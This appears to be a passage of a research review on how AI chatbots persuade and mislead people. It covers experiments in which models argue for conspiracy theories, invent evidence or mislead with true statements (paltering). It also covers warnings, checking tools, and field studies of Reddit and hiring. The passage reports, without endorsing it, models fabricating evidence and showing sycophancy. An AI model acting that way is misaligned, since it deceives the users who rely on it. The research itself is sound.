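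This study also has better evidence on falsehoods. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. If only accurate claims persuaded people, including inaccurate ones in the count should have made the prediction worse. Participants also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since those who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A false claim therefore appears to persuade people about as well as a true one.

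When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, most of the effect had worn off. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect.

Telling a newer model to present facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave seven models the instruction that had worked best in 2025 and tested them on 19,145 Americans. Overall, it did no better than a plain instruction to persuade. In the first of their two experiments, GPT-4.1 persuaded 12.7% of people with the instruction and 17.1% without it. The instruction changed the result by less than 1 percentage point for Claude and Grok. Conversations that relied heavily on sources and numbers were also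 no more persuasive than others.

These results don't rule out a link with information density, because Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the evidence was rather than counting claims. They do show that the same instruction can make one model more persuasive and another less so. Researchers should therefore test each new model rather than assume it will respond like the last one.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

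*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used conspiracy theories to test whether models can make people believe false claims. A change of opinion about raising the minimum wage would not show this, because that question is partly one of values. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

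The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each person to a model that argued either for or against the theory, and asked for the rating again after the conversation. In every experiment but the third, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

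These are the average changes in belief, in points:

| Experiment | Model | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Second | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Third | GPT-4o told to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Fourth | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
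| Fourth | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Fourth | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it. Its usual safeguards made no clear difference, because the standard version argued for the theories just as readily. Participants rated the model as equally unbiased whichever side it argued.

The experiments had no control group that went without a persuasive conversation, because earlier studies had found almost no change in such groups. The lack of a control group matters only for comparing the effects in the two directions. In the first experiment, the changes in the two groups differed by 25.7 points, and because assignment was random, the model's arguments must have caused nearly all of that difference. But if participants would have become 2 points more confident without the conversation, the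 true effects would be 11.6 points upwards and 14.1 points downwards.

The average shifts were similar, but the sizes of individual shifts differed. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points away from it, while 7% of those who heard arguments in favour moved at least 40 points towards it. The arguments in favour more often produced small shifts, leaving people with the impression that the theory might have some truth to it.

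A fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, behaved very differently from the three in the table. When the researchers told it to argue for a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. This shows that a capable model can resist an instruction to mislead, but it is little evidence of which company's chatbot is safest now, because newer models have since succeeded all four.

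Among the three models that complied, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the largest share and raised belief the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect the opposite if falsehoods made a model persuasive.

People who trusted AI more were swayed further in both directions, and frequent users of AI were swayed less. Political views made no reliable difference.

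### Misleading people with true statements

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the average increase in belief by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6, while arguments against the theories remained about as effective.

Some of the reduction came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. This happened 14.8% of the time, often because the model began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In these conversations, belief fell by 14.4 points. If x is the average change in the remaining 85.2%, then

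0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55,

which makes x about 7.8 points. So when the model did argue for a theory, it kept about two-thirds of its earlier effect, even though very few of its claims were false.

Costello and colleagues attribute this remaining effect to paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. For example, a model could support the theory about aircraft with the true claims that governments have seeded clouds to make rain and have run secret experiments on their own citizens. If it leaves out that the white trails behind aircraft are mostly ice crystals, a reader may conclude that the theory is probably right.

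The few remaining false claims may account for some of the effect. Conversations in this experiment contained about 12 specific, checkable claims, so a 5.9% false rate means about 0.7 false claims per conversation. To reduce the influence of false claims, the researchers looked at the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy. Belief still rose by 5.1 points in these, and by more than 10 points in the most accurate quarter of each of the first two experiments. This comparison is only suggestive, because theories with more true facts in their favour may be overrepresented in the most accurate quarter. A stricter test would have some people read a misleading selection of verified facts about a theory and others read a complete account of the same length.

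Accuracy audits can miss paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, because an auditor who checks each sentence separately will find nothing wrong. One remedy is to ask readers what they conclude from the whole answer and then check whether that conclusion is true.

### Corrections and feedback

After the final questions, everyone who had heard arguments for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to another chatbot, which rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than before the study began. In the second, it dropped by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points lower. The participant who had become 99% sure about the chemicals was 10% sure by the end.

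A belief that a chatbot has just created is therefore easy to reverse, at least straight away. These figures come from the same session, so they don't show whether the correction lasts. The notice and the rebuttal also came together, so we can't tell how well either would work alone. Rebuttals would presumably help less against paltering, which involves few false claims.

Outside a study, nobody tells users when a chatbot has misled them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice on their own. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that always argued for either the right answer or the wrong one, depending on the participant's group.

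When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the good chatbot 67% of the time and the bad one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the good chatbot persuaded participants 38% of the time and the bad one 48%. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive, so after five conversations participants had not learned which chatbot to trust.

The questions were so hard that students in a preliminary test got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to check the advice against. People who ask a chatbot about a subject they don't know are in the same position. True arguments had an advantage over false ones only when people were already very confident of their answer. This fits the finding that the most experienced radiologists were the best at rejecting wrong suggestions.

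### Believing a claim and posting it

People can spread a false belief by repeating it. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. For ethical reasons, nobody published the posts. The researchers counted participants as willing to promote the theory if their post supported it and they rated their likelihood of sharing the post above 50 out of 100.

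Arguments against the theories reduced the share of participants willing to promote their theory in these posts by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share willing to post against it by 22.2. After arguments for the theories, willingness to promote them rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

Private belief, by contrast, moved by about 20 points in each direction, averaged over these three models. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. In line with this, arguments against a theory made people less willing to promote it even when their belief in it had not fallen.

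In conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguments against the theories changed posting about three times as much as arguments for them. The researchers report a 28-fold difference for the full sample, but that sample includes GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories regardless of its instructions. The threefold figure better reflects how people respond to the two kinds of argument.

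Recording only posts would have missed most of the misleading models' effect, and recording only beliefs would have overstated how far the falsehoods might spread. Which measure matters more depends on the harm being studied. For example, someone who comes to believe that a vaccine is part of a plot can refuse it without posting about it.

### Ordinary research with a chatbot

Few people talk to a chatbot instructed to deceive them, so trials by the UK's AI Security Institute are closer to normal use. In these trials, which involved 2,858 people in total, chatbots improved political knowledge about as much as search engines did (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*).

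In the main trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics using either a search engine or a language model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

Researching statements made people believe true ones more and false ones less. It widened the gap in belief between the two by 0.26 on the researchers' scale (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). The effect differed by only 0.02 between chatbots and search engines, and people took about 18 minutes with a chatbot and 20 with a search engine.

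The trial shows that people learned from chatbots, but it doesn't establish that chatbots and search engines are equally good. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 as negligible. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, and they took this as support for equivalence because it contains the whole negligible range. To demonstrate equivalence, the interval would have to lie inside that range. The trial can't rule out a difference as large as half the benefit of doing research at all.

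Other experiments also found that people learn from chatbots. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two US survey experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People learned about as much with ChatGPT as with Google, and more than people who had neither. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters a chatbot with access to the official guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures. Those voters answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident than voters who used an ordinary digital version of the guide.

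These results are compatible with the conspiracy experiments because the chatbots had different instructions. Costello and colleagues told models to promote a theory and mostly allowed them to lie, while the main UK trial used models as people normally find them. If 1 in 100 chatbot users met a model told to mislead, and it raised their belief in a falsehood by 12 points, the average over all users would rise by 0.12 points. That is far too small a change for a trial of this size to detect, although the people affected would have been badly misled.

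A second UK trial, with 1,711 people, seems harder to reconcile with the other evidence. The researchers told GPT-4o either to persuade people or to agree with them, and neither version changed beliefs measurably more than the standard one. But the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, and the published comparison averages over both sides, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. The same can happen with a chatbot that agrees with everyone. The result shows that these instructions did not make people less informed on average, but the instructions could still have influenced people.

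AISI notes that the trials covered one country, a few models and short sessions. Journalists and researchers had also covered the topics thoroughly, so the results may not hold where there is a data void.

### Earlier experiments on propaganda and fact-checks

Before chatbots were common, researchers worried mostly that propagandists would use models to write articles. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested how persuasive such articles would be. They ran the study in December 2021 with GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models. They took six articles from covert campaigns linked to Russia or Iran and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same points, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico.

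The researchers asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with these points. Of those who read no article, 24.4% agreed, compared with 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4% of those who read the original human-written propaganda. When the researchers improved GPT-3's instructions and used only the best of its three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the original.

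The comparison with the original articles shows that a model could replace a human propagandist and be almost as persuasive. Another early experiment, by Spitale and colleagues, tested whether people could spot false tweets. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the experiment's 697 participants scored 0.92 out of 1 at recognising false tweets written by people and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3. The difference was small but statistically significant.

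Propagandists have since adopted the technology. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website posing as an American news outlet. The site mostly copied articles from other sites until September 2023, when it began rewriting them with an OpenAI model. The researchers could date the change because some articles still contained parts of the instructions to the model. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its busiest earlier period.

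In a survey experiment, Wack and colleagues found that the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones, so the propagandists seem to have gained mainly in quantity. Other changes at the site may have contributed to the rise in output, and the number of articles doesn't show how many people read or believed them. Models can now also argue with people directly, which may matter more. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

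DeVerna and colleagues also tested early on whether a model could help people recognise falsehoods. In their experiment, published in 2024, participants judged news headlines using fact-checks from an older version of ChatGPT. The model identified most of the false headlines, but on average its fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly labelled a true headline as false, people believed that headline less.

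Such mistakes matter because most headlines are true. If 900 of 1,000 headlines are true, and a model catches 90 of the 100 false ones but wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones, it will label 135 headlines false. A third of those labels (45) will be wrong.

Fact-checks by models have become more accurate since that version of ChatGPT. Quelle and Bovet (2024), in *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, found that GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3 and that models did better when they could look up information first. They did not test how the models' verdicts affected readers. Readers may trust a more accurate checker more, and so be less likely to question the mistakes it still makes.

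## Testing whether warnings and checking tools reduce the effect

Developers can reduce the harm from biased output by changing the model, for example by telling it to argue truthfully, but employers, schools and election officials usually can't. They can instead warn people, label AI-written text, offer ways to check answers or provide training, as some employers do with association tests before hiring. Experiments on these measures have produced conflicting results. A short warning roughly halved the influence of persuasive chatbots in one pair of experiments, but a warning about a biased writing assistant had no measurable effect in another.

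### How to test a safeguard

A warning that makes people reject everything an AI tells them will protect them from wrong advice and also cost them the right advice. To find out whether a warning does this, researchers randomly assign both the warning and the quality of the advice. Suppose 400 people each answer a yes-or-no question after seeing an AI's answer. Half of them get a warning first, and in each half the AI is right for 100 people and wrong for the other 100. These are the shares who follow the AI:

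| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 60% |
| Warning | 60% | 40% |

The warning cut reliance on wrong advice by 20 percentage points, but it cut reliance on right advice just as much. Researchers who tested only wrong advice would miss the second effect. If the AI is right 80% of the time in practice, people without the warning answer 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 72%, of questions correctly. People with the warning answer 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 60%, correctly, so the warning makes them less accurate. If it had left reliance on right advice at 80%, they would have answered 76% correctly.

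For opinions, which have no right answer, researchers can assign people to a slanted or a neutral chatbot, with or without a warning. Such a study has to be very large. In the earlier example, detecting a 5-point shift took 392 people per group. To detect that a warning halves the shift, researchers have to find a 2.5-point gap between two differences, and both differences vary by chance. The number of people in each of the four groups is then

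n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 2.5² = 3,136,

or about 12,500 in total, 16 times as many as before. Many researchers therefore leave out the neutral chatbot and compare only warned and unwarned users of the slanted one. This takes a quarter as many people, but it can't show whether the warning also makes people resist a balanced account.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured reliance on right and wrong advice separately. They had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered once alone, then again after seeing GPT-4o advice picked at random from good and bad versions. Some saw plain advice. Others saw advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or the reasoning without the final answer.

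The safeguards mostly reduced reliance on both good and bad advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between the two, and only on the logic questions. On those questions, participants got 36% right alone and 46% right with advice. They would have got 62% right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, so even with safeguards they missed much of the possible benefit.

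### Warnings about errors

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings with the task from their earlier experiments. In that task, a fictitious AI always misclassified one type of tissue sample, and participants later worked without it. In the first experiment, with 175 students, they told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and another that 80% were correct, which is the same information. In the other two, with 198 and 243 people, they gave one group a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

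These are the error rates on the samples that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment | Information | With the AI | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | None | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | None | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | None | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning, but no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

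Emphasising errors seems to work better than emphasising accuracy, but the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group without information, and only in the second half of the phase with the AI.

The general warning reduced errors by about 12 points in the second experiment and by about 3 points in the third while the AI was on. Each estimate is uncertain by around 10 points, so the two results are less contradictory than they look. Combining them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 9 points (95% interval roughly 1 to 16). The warning probably helps, but people who got it in the third experiment still made eight times as many errors as people who worked without the AI.

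Vicente and Matute also conclude that the warning in the third experiment reduced the errors people carried over after the AI was switched off. Warned participants did not differ significantly from those who had never had the AI, while unwarned participants did. But the difference between warned and unwarned participants, 15% against 24%, was not significant, so this conclusion is less secure.

In the first experiment, the information about errors did not make people less accurate when the AI was right. This is weak evidence that people still use good advice after a warning, because most participants could do the task well on their own, so ignoring the AI would have reduced their accuracy little. A harder task, in which people need the advice, would be a better test.

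### Warnings about slant and persuasion

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people before they wrote that the autocomplete suggestions would be biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message measurably reduced the shift in people's opinions. Williams-Ceci had expected a reduction because similar messages had protected people from misinformation in earlier research, she explains in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

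The researchers could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings. The 1,097 participants were divided among at least four groups: no assistant, an assistant without a warning, an assistant with a warning beforehand, and an assistant with a warning afterward. With four equal groups of about 274 people and a standard deviation of 1 point on the five-point scale, the margin of error for comparing two groups would be about 0.17 points. If the biased suggestions again shifted opinions by half a point, the researchers would probably have detected the effect of a warning that halved the shift, but could easily have missed the effect of one that reduced it by a quarter.

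*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments, with 3,208 Americans, on whether warnings make chatbots less persuasive. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political issues with Grok 4.5, and the researchers had told the models to change participants' minds. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%).

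The reduction averaged 2.1 points on a 100-point scale (0.7 to 3.4). The percentage is harder to interpret than the points because some of the change in opinion may not be due to persuasion. Except with people near the middle of the scale, the model always argued against the participant's first answer, and extreme answers tend to drift back toward the middle anyway. For example, if opinions moved 8 points without a warning and 4 with one, the measured reduction would be 50%. If 2 points of the movement in each case would have occurred without any persuasion, the warning would have cut persuasion from 6 points to 2, or by 67%.

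A warning can also make people less open to correction. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic belief they held but most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told the model to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

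Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read no message, and by 0.86 points among those who read the stronger message. The stronger message therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%), and the lighter one reduced it by 23%. The share of people who completely abandoned their misconception fell from 34% to 22%. The AI was right in this experiment, as in the "AI is right" column of the two-by-two example, so the lost persuasion is a drawback of the warning.

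Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI and take this as a sign that their warning was fairly targeted. But people can trust AI in general and still ignore a particular correct answer. Giving the same warning before truthful and misleading conversations would show whether it helps people tell the two apart.

Labelling text as AI-written is a weaker measure, because it identifies the author without suggesting that the text is one-sided. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have proposed or adopted such labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that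 a human policy expert did, and named no author to the rest.

The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Support differed by 0.1 points between people who saw the AI label and people who saw no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0), so the label could not have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. It called the model an expert, which may have offset some distrust, and a plainer label might work differently.

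### Why the results differ

Warnings may help more when people can check the advice against a right answer. This could partly explain why they worked for the tissue samples, which had a right answer, but not for opinions about the death penalty, which don't. A right answer isn't necessary, though, because the warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments worked on political issues that had none. Bo and colleagues found that the same reminder improved people's reliance on advice for logic questions, where they could examine the argument, but not for estimates of beans, many of which were hidden. This is only weak evidence that being able to check the advice matters, because the two tasks differ in other ways.

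The evidence is mixed on whether warnings need to be specific. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand told some participants exactly which side the model would argue for, which reduced the shift by 3.5 points. A general warning reduced it by 3.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DiGiuseppe and Robison found an effect from messages that named a political direction but none from a general notice about bias in AI.

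These two results are compatible if people resist when they have a reason to see the model as an opponent. The general warning that worked mentioned persuasion and manipulation, while the notice that failed described AI systems as helpful tools that may still be biased despite their designers' efforts. In the conversations DiGiuseppe and Robison recorded, people who had read the stronger message wrote more and argued more, which fits this explanation. To test it directly, researchers would have to vary the mention of intent and the political direction separately in the same experiment.

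Who delivers the warning may also matter. People might believe an election official but dismiss a politician from the other party, or take a company's warning about its own product especially seriously. None of these experiments varied the messenger. A researcher could test this by attributing the same warning to different sources and comparing the effects.

The experiments also differ in how the AI influences people. People in a conversation can recognise the chatbot's arguments and object to them, while autocomplete suggestions become part of what people write. A warning before the task may not help much once someone is busy finishing a sentence. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings might have to appear alongside the suggestions to work. Nobody has yet tested the same warning on people who see the same arguments in a chat and in autocomplete, so researchers can't yet separate this explanation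 from differences in wording or sample size.

### Tools for checking an answer

A developer can give people a button that checks an AI's answer instead of telling them to be careful. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers randomly varied how conversational its tone was and whether participants saw a small warning icon, a checking button they had to click, a checking button they could ignore, or none of these.

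McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that participants found false information more credible when the tone was more conversational. An icon alone did not solve the problem. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half clicked it when given the choice.

People who choose to check an answer may have doubted it already. Suppose 50 sceptics rate an answer's credibility at 3 out of 7 and 50 trusting people rate it at 5. If only the sceptics click the button to check it, the people who checked will report less trust than the others even if checking changed nobody's mind. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing everyone who had to click with everyone who had no button. The experiment also can't show whether checking would have preserved or increased trust in true answers, because all the answers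 it used were false.

Reminders to check AI answers may not lead people to check them. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) varied several features of AI search answers at once and found that cues to verify did not make people more likely to verify. People were less likely to check answers with highly credible sources, which makes them more likely to miss it when a model cites a reputable outlet for a claim the outlet never made.

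### Knowing about AI

Fisher and colleagues found some evidence that slanted chatbots had less effect on people who said they knew more about AI than the general population. Among Democrats discussing conservative topics, the effect was significantly smaller for those who reported knowing more. In the budget task, the researchers found only borderline differences, for two of the spending areas.

This result is a correlation because the researchers did not randomly assign people to know more about AI. People who know more may also be better educated, more confident in their political views or more used to arguing with chatbots, and any of these could explain why the AI influenced them less. The researchers also asked about AI knowledge after the conversations, so the experience could have influenced the answers, and people who say they know a lot about AI may not.

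Researchers have to teach a randomly chosen group to find out whether knowledge itself protects people. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) did this with 274 people in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. One group completed an interactive tutorial in which they played a language model in training, predicting words and choosing between replies. The other group watched a video about the history of AI. Each person then used a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels while promoting some of them.

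The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% compared with the video. If half of the video group were persuaded, about 37% of the tutorial group would be. The 95% interval runs from a 1% to a 66% reduction, so the benefit could be trivial or large. Fewer people in the tutorial group gave to the charity, although the groups for each task were small. Those who gave donated more on average than donors in the video group ($72 against $63), while those who paid the chatbot that named no cause paid less ($43 against $61). The tutorial might have made people more discerning, but it might also have changed which people paid.

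The tutorial included examples of manipulation and emotional appeals, so it may have worked partly as a long warning. Comparing it with a version that taught only how models learn would show whether technical knowledge adds any protection.

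## Looking for effects outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, people choose what to ask a chatbot and also hear from many other sources. Researchers can rarely assign people at random to see biased output, so they look for its effects in records of what people wrote, asked and decided.

### Studying exposure that nobody assigned

One approach compares behaviour before and after the release of a chatbot. The main risk is that something else changed at the same time. To reduce this risk, researchers subtract the change in a comparison group that the release could not have affected, a method called difference in differences. If the share of hostile posts on a forum falls from 20% to 16% after a release, and fell from 20% to 19% over the same months a year earlier, the estimated effect is a fall of 3 percentage points. The estimate is right only if, without the release, the share would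 have fallen by as much as it did the year before.

Chatbot outages allow a similar comparison. They usually have technical causes, so little else should change at the same time. But they tend to be too short for studying effects that build up over months, and users can switch to another chatbot.

Comparing heavy users with light users has the same self-selection problem as comparing users with non-users. Following the same people for months removes fixed differences such as age, but someone may still start asking a chatbot about politics because they are already becoming more political.

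Conversation logs show what people asked and what answers they got. But the logs usually end when the user leaves, so they don't show what the user believed or did afterward.

Researchers can also track AI-made content on platforms. Here the main threat is detection, since AI-written text carries no reliable mark.

### Political comments on Reddit after ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) used 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, to compare the three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with the three months after. The researchers then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier from the change they found.

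The researchers measured each comment's slant using phrases that one party's members said more often than the other's in Congress in 2021. For example, "gun violence" moves a comment's score towards −1 (liberal), and "illegal immigrants" moves it towards +1 (conservative). They classed each commenter as liberal-leaning, neutral or conservative-leaning by the average slant of their comments from June to November 2021.

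Relative to the year before, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.0030 to the left after ChatGPT's release, and those by conservative-leaning authors moved 0.0026 to the right. Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT increased polarisation. The shift is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. They describe it as enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, but at least half of all comments score exactly zero, so even a tiny shift moves a comment past many others.

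The published estimates can be rearranged to show each period separately. These are the changes in average slant since September–November 2021, with positive numbers meaning more conservative:

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022–February 2023, after ChatGPT | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

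After ChatGPT's release, both groups moved very slightly to the left, and the distance between them did not grow. The estimated effect comes almost entirely from the previous winter, when both groups moved towards the centre.

The likely reason is regression to the mean, the same drift from extreme to milder values that affects repeated opinion ratings. The researchers classified commenters as liberal-leaning partly from what they wrote in September–November 2021, the months before the comparison year's December cutoff. Some of these commenters happened to use more Democratic phrases than usual in those months. In December they went back to normal, which looks like moderation. Nothing similar happened a year later, because by then the classification was a year old. Subtracting the first change from the second therefore produces apparent polarisation even if nobody's comments changed after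 ChatGPT's release.

If this explanation is right, authors who seldom comment should also regress most and so show the largest effect, because an average of a few comments is more erratic than an average of hundreds. The estimated effect was about four times as large for them as for active authors. Wang and colleagues instead attribute this gap to the less active authors using ChatGPT more heavily.

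They also tested for other causes by pretending that ChatGPT came out on a different date. With the date moved back a year, liberal-leaning authors seemed to move 0.0033 to the right and conservative-leaning ones 0.0030 to the left. With the date moved back six months, the shifts were 0.0036 and 0.0020 in the same directions. The researchers take this as evidence that polarisation was not already growing, but a false date should give a result near zero, and these shifts are about as large as the main finding. In both tests, one of the two years crosses the beginning or end of the classification period, which is where regression to the mean would appear.

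The third false date was 8 November 2022, the day of the US midterm elections, three weeks before ChatGPT's release. This test avoids those boundaries, and both groups moved left only slightly, by 0.0009 and 0.0004. The election therefore doesn't seem to have caused a sudden change in slant. Classifying authors by their comments from early 2021, outside all the months compared, would show whether any polarisation remains.

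The measure of slant also has problems. Someone who attacks Republicans over "voter ID laws" gets a conservative score for using the phrase. Wang and colleagues compared their scores with those of seven machine-learning classifiers and found positive but weak relationships, the strongest corresponding to a correlation of about 0.03.

### Guessing which comments had help from AI

Nobody knows which commenters used ChatGPT, so Wang and colleagues estimated its use from writing style. They measured each comment's length, its use of the passive voice, and how predictable its words were to an older model, GPT-2. They also estimated the probability that a human wrote each comment, using a detector that OpenAI built before ChatGPT existed.

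The detector gave the average comment a 29% chance of being human, even though about half of the study period fell at least nine months before ChatGPT's release. The researchers labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest scores "LLM-assisted", so the size of this group reflects their cutoff, not how many people used AI. If 5% of all comments had help from AI and the detector put 90% of those in this group, 85% of the group would have been written without AI.

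The detector gave one comment, which its author introduced as "ChatGPT's take", a 13% chance of being human. A quarter of all comments scored below 1%, so this openly AI-written comment probably counted as human. Wang and colleagues argue that errors average out over millions of comments, but this is true only of random errors. If a detector consistently mistakes long, formal human writing for AI, averaging over more comments won't remove the error.

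The researchers found that replies labelled LLM-assisted moved further from their author's usual slant towards that of the post they answered, whichever side the post was on. This is a sign of sycophancy and fits the laboratory finding that chatbots tend to agree with users. But comments with that label are also longer, and a long human reply has more room to repeat a post's phrases. Running the same comparison on replies from 2021, before ChatGPT was released, would show how much of the pattern is due to AI.

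The fall in hostility is harder to dismiss, because it did occur in the months after ChatGPT's release. Wang and colleagues scored hostility by how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate". The score fell by about 0.004, or 3 to 4% of a standard deviation, in both political groups. It had hardly changed the winter before. A separate measure of toxic language fell by less than 1% of a standard deviation.

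The midterms matter more for hostility. The months before ChatGPT's release included an election campaign and the same months of 2021 did not, so hostility may have fallen simply because the campaign ended. The tests with false dates covered only slant. Hostility also fell in comments labelled human, and it fell more among active authors, who showed fewer signs of using AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments changed the tone of the whole forum, but the end of a campaign would calm everyone too. Comparing the winters after the 2018 and 2022 midterms would help separate these explanations.

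### Four million job applications

With a company's own records, researchers don't have to guess who was exposed to AI. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is based on 4,197,168 job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking. For each job, a model compared each applicant's play with that of current employees and either recommended the applicant or didn't.

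The predictive tool scored applicants but generated no text, so its results can't show how biased a language model would be at the same task. But the study shows what researchers can learn from real decisions, and how much their findings depend on the unit of analysis they choose.

US regulators look for adverse impact with the four-fifths rule. They divide each group's pass rate by the highest group's pass rate and treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign if the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which does not indicate adverse impact under this rule.

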